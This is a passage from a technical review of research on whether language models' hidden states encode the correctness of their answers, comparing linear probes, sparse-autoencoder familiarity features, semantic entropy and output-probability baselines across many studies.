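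The table gives AUROCs for the post-trained versions of both models. The pronoun task, Winobias, tests whether job stereotypes affect how a model interprets "he" and "she". The last row uses the lowest raw score that the model gave to any token of the exact answer, instead of a probe.

| Where the score comes from | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, pronouns | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, pronouns | Llama, maths |
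|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, end of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Output score, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The signal is strong right after the question, fades as the model writes, and peaks at the exact answer. On trivia, the probe on Llama already scored 0.77 before the model wrote anything, so most of what it detected didn't depend on the written answer. Probing at the answer improved the score much more in maths than on trivia.

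Probes fitted on one dataset seldom worked well on another. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but none could fall below it, because Orgad and colleagues counted a reversed ranking as a success, turning 0.3 into 0.7. The transferred probes also rarely did better than the output score. Those that did were mostly transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one, which agrees with what Azizian and colleagues found for answers.

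### Familiar names

One thing that a state can mark before any answer exists is whether the model recognises the subject. Evidence for this comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j .$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_j$ is a direction called a feature, and for any one state nearly all the strengths $a_j$ are zero.

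Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They found some features that, for all four types, were active on known entities but not unknown ones, or the reverse. One feature in the 2-billion-parameter model is active on unknown names, including the invented player Wilson Brown, the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

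These features affect whether the chat version of Gemma answers. When Ferrando and colleagues pushed its states along the unknown-entity feature, it declined almost every question in a test set about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing the same direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Pushing along the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Ferrando and colleagues used large pushes, about twice the length of the hidden state, but they also tested random features at the same strength as a control. The dictionary came from the base model, so next-token training had already produced the familiarity signal. Post-training seems to have connected it to refusal.

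The features also affect recall. Certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, copy an entity's attributes to the position where the model produces its answer. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the unknown-entity feature to a known name's state makes them attend less to that name.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses by default, and features for familiar entities suppress the refusal. This can lead to wrong answers when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact requested. Suppose a model has read a footballer's name thousands of times but has never seen his birthday. The name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, so the model writes a date that is almost certainly wrong.

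The mechanism tracks familiarity rather than truth. A model computes its state at the name before it writes an answer, so that state is the same whether the date it then writes is right or wrong. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict mistakes when the model does answer. The best one in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 when measured at a token just before the answer. In ordinary text, this feature responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation", so it seems to represent something being unknown.

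*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. It distinguishes errors that have no basis in what the model has learned from errors that follow a strong but misleading association. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital because the two words often occur together would be making the second kind of error. According to the paper, the model produces such errors through much the same internal process as correct recall. If so, a probe should detect the first kind of error much more easily than the second.

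Familiarity also seems to determine what information a probe relies on. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the answers of 12 models on four question sets. They then blocked information from the question's key words, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", by setting later tokens' attention to those words to zero in every layer up to the probe's. If this changed the probe's prediction, they called the case question-anchored, and if not, answer-anchored.

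Sorting cases this way would create two groups even if there were only one mechanism that varied in strength, so the other tests matter more. One test took questions that a model had answered correctly and swapped in the subject of another question. The probes' classifications changed far more often in question-anchored cases than in the others. Another test deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone, which changed the probe's output substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in the others. The best evidence for two separate kinds of case is that the distribution of a measure of how much the question's key words influenced the probe had two distinct peaks, one of them near zero.

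Question-anchored answers were more often right and concerned better-known subjects, while answer-anchored ones tended to concern obscure subjects. This is what one would expect if a model can check an answer against the question only when it has stored the fact. The answer-anchored signal is more puzzling. "Columbia" is the right capital for South Carolina and the wrong one for Ohio, so a probe that relies on that word alone can't be detecting an error. At most it detects the kind of answer that tends to be wrong. (An answer that repeats the subject, such as "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia", does contain the whole claim.)

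The distinction still helps in practice. Luo and colleagues used the hidden state to predict the kind of case, then adjusted how strongly the answer's tokens attended to the question's. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.83 on trivia questions and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

### What the question already predicts

A probe that reads a model's hidden states at the end of a question may be detecting only that the question is hard. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026), Vladimir Kazei tested how often this happens by comparing probes with classifiers that had no access to the hidden states.

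Many test sets mix well-known facts with events after the model's training cutoff, so a probe can predict errors just from the presence of "2025" in the question. Kazei therefore added obscure older facts, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The full set has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the 143 well-known questions, 33% of the 153 obscure ones and 20% of the 488 about events after the cutoff. Overall, it answered 235 questions correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused to answer 147.

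The comparison used four baselines. One counts words in the question, and another uses numerical features of the text. A third adds the subject area, and the fourth also adds whether the question is well known, obscure or recent. This last baseline is deliberately generous, because it includes the question writer's estimate of difficulty. The table shows by how many percentage points the best probe's accuracy exceeded the best baseline's. PopQA and TriviaQA are existing sets of factual questions.

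| Model | Right answer or not, new set | Refusal or wrong answer, new set | Right answer or not, PopQA | Right answer or not, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.4 | +7.4 | +4.4 | +9.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | a few points | +16.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | a few points | +2.2 | +24.9 | +21.3 |

For Qwen, the margin of 2.4 points is smaller than the variation between test splits. It persisted under resampling, but on the obscure questions alone the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best baseline. The experimenter could therefore have got almost all of this probe's information about correctness from the question. Some reference answers in the new set are wrong, but the margins stayed positive when a stricter grader with web access relabelled all the answers.

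The probe for refusal did better, but its target was easier. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction corresponds closely to the token "as", so it was detecting the word the model was about to write. When Kazei pushed the states for wrongly answered questions along this direction, nearly all the responses opened like refusals, but only about 30% actually refused, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening word without changing the hidden state had about the same effect. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, while 93% to 100% of the right answers stayed right. Pushing along the direction for correctness gave no comparable control.

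Kazei explains the contrast by arguing that a model must represent a refusal it is about to produce, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, because correctness is a relation between the answer and the world. Refusal also isn't the default in every model. Qwen refused only questions about events after the cutoff. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, it tried to answer other questions however little it had learned about them.

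Llama gave a very different result, with margins of 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA that are hard to attribute to the wording of the questions. Size doesn't explain the gap, because the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Refusals don't explain it either, since leaving them out still gave margins of 20.8 and 17.7 points. Llama's probes also worked on question sets they weren't fitted on. Averaged over the three sets, a probe beat a constant guess of the more common label by 18.9 points on its own set and by 15.2 on the others, so 81% of the margin carried over. A constant guess is easier to beat than the question-based baselines, so some of what carried over could still reflect question difficulty. For Gemma and Qwen, none of the margin carried over.

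Kazei suspects that post-training is the cause. Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. No experiment has yet tested this by varying post-training within one model family. If Kazei is right, developers can strengthen a model's internal signal of correctness by training it to decline questions it gets wrong.

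All these probes read the last token of the prompt, so the weak result for Qwen doesn't rule out a stronger signal at the answer itself. Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal there in other models.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

No baseline can include everything that makes a question hard. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question is cleaner, because the question's difficulty and the fame of its subject are the same for both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports this comparison for Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times on every token. The model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

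In an earlier version of the experiment, the probe read each response up to the line that gave the final answer. An audit found that 56% of the responses had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far.

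Much of this advantage disappeared when the baseline included question difficulty. On 1,164 new and harder questions, token probabilities combined with six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, scored 0.681. The hidden states alone scored 0.683. Combining all of these raised the score to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain just included zero.

Comparing answers to the same question gave clearer results. The probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Because both answers in a pair were to the same question, the question's difficulty can't explain this result, but timing might. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier than the right one 78% of the time. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came earlier and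 in 52% of the others, so it may have been detecting that the model was reaching a conclusion early. A simple classifier given only the words of the same 48 tokens also did about as well as the probe.

The result has not yet held up elsewhere. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on grade-school maths and in 57% with a sister model on the logic task, and both intervals included chance. Kirin also tried seven variants of pushing the model's states along directions derived from the probe, and none improved the model's answers. The probe did help to decide which finished answers to accept. When 70% of answers were accepted, 92.6% of them were right, against 88.4% when the selection used only surface features such as length and token probability.

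The signal develops over the repeated passes. In a separate test with finished answers, a probe at layer 8 picked one of the best candidates in 40% of groups after one pass, 56% after two and 63% after three, compared with 28% by chance. This kind of probe also worked on an ordinary model, so the signal doesn't depend on the looped design.

Orgad and colleagues had already compared answers to the same question, using the hidden states at complete answers. They sampled 30 responses to each question and selected the one the probe scored highest. This raised Mistral's accuracy on trivia, pronouns and maths, by 30 to 40 points in some cases. The gains were largest on questions where the model mostly gave the same wrong answer, divided its responses between a right and a wrong answer, or gave many different answers. On those questions, the probe tended to score the right answer highest from the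 hidden states, although the model usually wrote something else.

Part of that gain comes from how the questions were grouped. On questions where the most common answer is wrong, choosing that answer always fails, so almost any other rule will do better. The improvement across all the questions doesn't depend on this grouping. It suggests that a model sometimes responds differently to the right answer once that answer is in its input, even if it seldom produces it.

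### Errors that a model repeats

A probe can detect that a model has no settled answer more easily than it can detect that the model's settled answer is wrong. Orgad and colleagues used their 30 samples to sort trivia questions into types and fitted a probe to recognise each type. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which the model repeated the same wrong answer at least half the time.

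Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, investigated what a model learns when a developer trains it to report its chance of being right. They used multiple-choice questions and defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave the correct option. They also measured its consistency,

$$C = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M},$$

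where $M$ is the number of options and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Consistency doesn't depend on which option is correct, as three cases with four options show.

| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on the correct option, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97 on one wrong option, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
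| 0.25 on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

Yax and colleagues trained ten small models, each with a linear probe attached, to predict their accuracy before answering. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics never appeared in training. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04. After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73.

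Much of that improvement came from confidence tracking consistency, or how reliably the model chose the same answer. On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and it was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence no longer correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency. Across all the datasets, confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on questions further away.

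Their explanation is that a model can learn to register how concentrated its own answers are, which works on any subject, and can separately learn from its training results which topics it tends to get wrong, as an outside observer might. They suggest that errors a model makes very consistently may be undetectable from its internal states, because its false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones.

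That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Their probes scored the question before the model had answered, so the score was the same whichever answer followed. Orgad and colleagues read the model's state at an answer it had written, and their probe sometimes picked out a right answer that the model rarely gave. A model's state before it answers may mark only how settled the answer is, while its state afterwards can contain information about whether the answer fits the question.

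### Telling error apart from what accompanies it

Two comparisons would help to settle what these probes detect. The first is between the right answer to a question and a wrong answer that the model gives more often. The second uses different questions that are equally difficult and about equally familiar subjects. The model should answer each question the same way every time, but be right on some questions and wrong on others. Popular misconceptions would be a good source of questions it consistently gets wrong. In both comparisons, the probe should read the model's state at the answer. The table shows the results to expect if the probe detects only one property.

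| Property the probe detects | Same question, wrong answer more common | Matched questions, one fixed answer to each |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Favours right answers | Favours right answers |
| Unfamiliar subject | No preference | No preference |
| Difficult question | No preference | No preference |
| Answers that vary between attempts | No preference | No preference |
| An answer the model seldom gives | Favours wrong answers | No preference |

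Unfamiliarity and difficulty give the same pattern here, so separating them takes hard questions about famous subjects and easy ones about obscure subjects.

The choice among 30 responses comes close to the first comparison, and its results support a mark of error, at least for questions that the model can sometimes answer. None of these studies made the second comparison, but the low scores for repeated errors suggest that it would show at most a weak mark of error. The hidden states clearly mark unfamiliar names and unsettled answers, and difficulty accounts for much of what some correctness probes detect. The evidence for a mark of error itself is strongest when the model can produce the right answer and weakest when it has learned the wrong one.

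## Whether the signal is hidden or already in the output probabilities

Researchers often summarize probing studies with the slogan that language models "know more than they show", and Orgad and colleagues put a version of it in their title. The slogan implies that a model's hidden states separate right from wrong better than its output does. Whether that is true depends on what counts as output. A chatbot's user sees one answer. Someone who asks the same question ten times also sees how much the answers vary, and a developer can often read the probabilities of answers that the model didn't write. A probe might easily separate right from wrong better than the single answer does and still add no information beyond the probabilities.

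A model computes its output probabilities from its last hidden state, so the hidden states contain all the information about the input that the probabilities do, and can contain more. To test whether the difference between true and false sentences is hidden, researchers therefore have to measure how much information about it is lost between the hidden states and the output.

### Probes that disagree with the answers

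In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of two old base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with the predictions of linear probes on their last layer. The table gives accuracy in percent on yes-or-no search questions, two-option science exam questions, and true or false claims.

| Questions and model | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Search, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 |
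| Search, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Science, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 |
| Science, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| Claims, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 |
| Claims, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probe was always more accurate than the model's output, but seldom because it was confidently right where the model was confidently wrong, which some earlier writers had called "deception". Liu and colleagues found a significant number of such cases only among the claims, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, since it gave middling probabilities on questions where the model gave a high probability to a wrong answer. The model did better than the probe on some questions, and a weighted average of the two reached 90.5% accuracy on the science questions with GPT-J, so the output contained information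 that the probe had missed.

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on many labelled examples, while the models were given none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it scored 6.9 percentage points higher than the probe on science and 4.0 higher on the claims, but 1.7 lower on the search questions.

### Ranking the possible answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the slogan a precise definition. Take a question, a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and a score for each answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that score, is

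$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{number of pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score based on its internal computations gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities. One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma 2 9B. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

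| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, does better than the probability of writing the answer. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its scores are all below 0.5, so with the usual cut-off it would reject every answer, including the right ones. This does not affect $K$, which depends only on the order of the scores.

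The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. The probe had a higher average $K$ than any output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to 0.70 versus 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because P(True) worked well for Llama.

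For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This limits what a developer can gain by sampling many answers and using the probe to pick one. Doing so raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the samples.

This is the best evidence for a gap on factual questions, but it doesn't meet the definition, which requires the probe to beat every possible output score. Gekhman and colleagues tried three scores and didn't fit any of them to labelled answers, whereas they trained the probe on about 2,000 questions. An answer that never appears in 1,000 direct attempts may also appear if the model reasons first. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that letting them think before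 answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

### Finding errors from the answers alone

Some errors show up without any access to probabilities or hidden states. Asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right protein variant in one attempt and a different one in the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such arbitrary errors confabulations and detect them by sampling ten answers. Another language model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The semantic entropy is then

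$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$, or in a simpler version just their share of the sample. If ten answers split into groups of six, three and one, the simpler version gives 1.3 bits. If all ten agree it gives zero, even when they are all wrong, so the method misses errors that a model repeats.

Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a linear classifier on the last hidden state. Many errors can therefore be detected without examining a model's hidden states. The classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset, so the hidden states may still contain at least as much information as the ten sampled answers.

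### A model that always answers YES

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where a signal gets lost. The paper tests Qwen3-0.6B, a post-trained model with 600 million parameters, by giving it a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asking whether the conclusion follows. The 600 arguments came from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. Every argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a single change that made it invalid, such as adding a "not" or swapping two names.

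The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on structures absent from its training data. Taken alone, these results would strongly suggest hidden knowledge.

Villuri and colleagues then looked at the output margin, the raw score for YES minus the raw score for NO. With no probe or training, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so valid conclusions usually got a higher margin than invalid ones. But all the margins were positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, which means the model would pick YES for every conclusion if it had to choose between the two words.

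Four invented margins, in units of one standard deviation, show how this works.

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 4.6 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.9 | YES | 1.3 | YES |
| Valid | 5.1 | YES | 0.5 | YES |
| Invalid | 4.2 | YES | −0.4 | NO |
| Invalid | 3.2 | YES | −1.4 | NO |

The margins rank the conclusions perfectly, and subtracting one number raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. In the real data the two groups overlap, and their averages are 1.72 standard deviations apart (now measured within each group). If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages is 0.86 standard deviations from each, and about 80.5% of the conclusions fall on the correct side. Villuri and colleagues got 81.0% when they chose the threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30. Subtracting the median margin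 worked equally well and needs no labelled examples, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid, which a user would rarely know.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt did nearly the same thing. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, accuracy rose to about 82%, and the margins stayed in largely the same order. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, so reasoning probably adds computation as well as moving the threshold.

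A factorial experiment with five models and different prompt wordings had the same result. Across 90 versions that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The explanation failed when the prompt assigned arbitrary letters to the two answers. With one ordering of the options, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Shifting the threshold could not correct that ranking.

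A misplaced threshold might also explain some older results. GPT-J's 50.4% accuracy on true or false claims, and the near-chance answers that Azaria and Mitchell got from OPT, could come from models that gave nearly every statement the same label. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from a model that lacks the information. A misplaced threshold doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order.

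### Larger models and a maze

The gap between the probe and the margin nearly disappeared in larger models of the same family.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy after moving the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
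| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gap in AUROC, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The remaining gaps of 0.010 and 0.008 are just large enough to distinguish from zero. They still matter for some errors, because the probe correctly judged 63% of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong.

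The probe was probably detecting plausibility in part. A probe on the 0.6B model still had an AUROC of 0.817 with the premises removed from the input. Conclusions that swapped the roles of two things were harder to spot without the premises, because both versions used the same words. The AUROC on these was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model did compare some conclusions with their premises.

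To remove plausibility altogether, Villuri and colleagues built a maze task. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone didn't indicate the answer, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so the probe doesn't score high on every task.

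On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is wider than the one in the logic task, though Villuri and colleagues treat this as a smaller version of the logic result. In this task, which has the best control for plausibility, the margin showed less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, so most of the signal that the probe found was missing from the output scores. This result comes from one very small model that could barely do the task, but it is a reason to doubt their broader conclusion that output scores already contain most of what people call hidden knowledge.

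### What a written answer gives away

When a model judges a supplied conclusion, it writes only one word. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusion themselves, which is closer to how people use them. Probes on the hidden states seemed to predict which conclusions were correct, but a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness, did better. For the 4B model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. The models failed mostly by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which can be recognized from the text alone.

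The grading method also affected the results. When Villuri and colleagues graded answers by counting matching keywords, the labels partly reflected wording, so anything that captured wording could predict them. The visible features and the probe then scored about the same, 0.870 and 0.856. Even before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises, predicted correctness better than any probe when tested on new structures.

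They conclude that published results on generated answers could have the same explanation. This is a good reason to use better controls, but it doesn't invalidate every earlier result. For example, "Hartford" and "New Haven" are both complete, well-formed answers to a question about Connecticut's capital, so neither length nor format reveals which is wrong.

### Two ways to read a multiple-choice answer

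There are two common ways to read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In the lettered format, the prompt lists all the options, and the model's choice is the letter with the highest probability. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the choice is the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, usually after a correction for length. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 22 models in *Models Know Models Best*.

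| Benchmark | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU (academic and professional exams) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 34.4% | 70.8% |

A probe that scored 60% on MMLU would be 20 points above the cloze score and nearly 4 points below the lettered one. The model would therefore appear to have a lot of hidden knowledge if the cloze score were the baseline, and none if the lettered score were. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, had already explained why cloze scoring can understate a model. The score depends on how natural an answer's wording is as well as how likely the answer is to be correct, and the model can't compare the options. An obscure line from *Macbeth* may get a low score simply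 because people seldom write such sentences.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) chose among answer options using the direction from the hidden states of wrong answers to those of right ones. This method was correct more often than cloze scoring, their main baseline, with the largest gains on TruthfulQA. They suggest that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model uses in its output. Beating cloze scoring doesn't establish this, because asking the model to choose a lettered option might have recovered the same information from the output. On TruthfulQA, the direction may also reflect the style of the right answers, which often reject an assumption in the question.

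Comparing a direction with the lettered format is also uneven, because the lettered format lets the model compare all the options, while a method that scores one answer at a time doesn't. A direction could be less accurate than the lettered format and still carry information that the output probabilities lack.

Probes sometimes beat the model's own choices on multiple-choice questions. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, report this for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on every benchmark they tried. Villuri and colleagues reply that one should first check how much of such a gap would close after correcting the output scores.

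In one setting, a simple correction isn't enough. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied models that choose the better of two answers, using a test set in which the more polished answer is the worse one. Even after averaging over both orders of the answers, 50 models agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes on their hidden states reached 84.6%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so much of the probes' success could come from length. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still scored 68.6%. However, the labels are people's preferences, not facts, and the probes' advantage disappeared on two tasks where the models graded one answer at a time.

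### How much hidden states add

A probe and an output score can both predict errors well by detecting the same thing. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested what a hidden-state probe adds to everything available from outside the model. They first trained a classifier on the question, the answer's text, format and token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added the probe's output and measured the improvement in AUROC.

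They used two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, a model supplies the catalogue code of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counts as wrong if it contains a code that doesn't exist. The other task is multiple choice.

| Model and task | Outside information | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
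| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. Used alone, the hidden states performed best in the recall task, where they added least. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, but for Qwen the code itself predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98, since a classifier can learn which codes are invented. The same codes could also appear in both the training and test data.

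Absolute gains can understate the recall results, because the outside information left little room for improvement. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gains were about 14% for both models on recall, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and when Li and colleagues gave the baseline the full explanation, Llama's absolute gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387.

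Another baseline is a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used either a model's own hidden states or those of a similar model to predict from the question whether the model would answer correctly. The two usually worked about equally well, as one would expect if the probes mainly detected difficulty, since the models succeeded or failed together on roughly 80% of the factual questions. On factual questions that only one of the models got right, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5%, but they had no advantage on maths. The factual advantage is a small but fairly specific sign of what a particular model has stored, and it agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models.

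### A visible signal is still an internal one

If most of the signal is already in the output scores, a defender of the original claim might say that the hidden states contain nothing special. But the margin comes from those states. In Qwen3-0.6B it equals

$$m = u \cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the last hidden state, after normalisation, and $u$ is the difference between the weights that the model uses to score YES and NO. This is the formula for a linear probe, except that the weights are part of the model and no experimenter fitted them to labelled examples. An AUROC of 0.887 for the margin therefore means that the last hidden state differs systematically between valid and invalid conclusions. In one respect it is better evidence than a probe's score, because nobody can object that the experimenter trained the probe to find the difference.

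The same reasoning applies to semantic entropy, though the internal difference behind it may be only a mark of an unsettled answer.

The logic result also appears in the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, so post-training can't account for it. The base model's margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.91, but the model answered YES to nearly everything because the average margin was 2.6 standard deviations above zero. Next-token training had produced both the separation and the offset that kept it from affecting the answers.

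## Whether the model uses the signal when it answers

According to the use reading, a model may carry an internal difference between true and false sentences but doesn't use it to produce its output. The output margin shows this to be wrong in one narrow sense, since it varies with whether a conclusion is valid and the model converts it directly into the probabilities of YES and NO. But the margin is the last thing the model computes before it answers. Most truth probes are applied to earlier layers, and later layers might not use the directions found there. To test whether they do, researchers add a direction to the model's hidden states, or remove it, and check whether the output changes.

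### What adding and removing can prove

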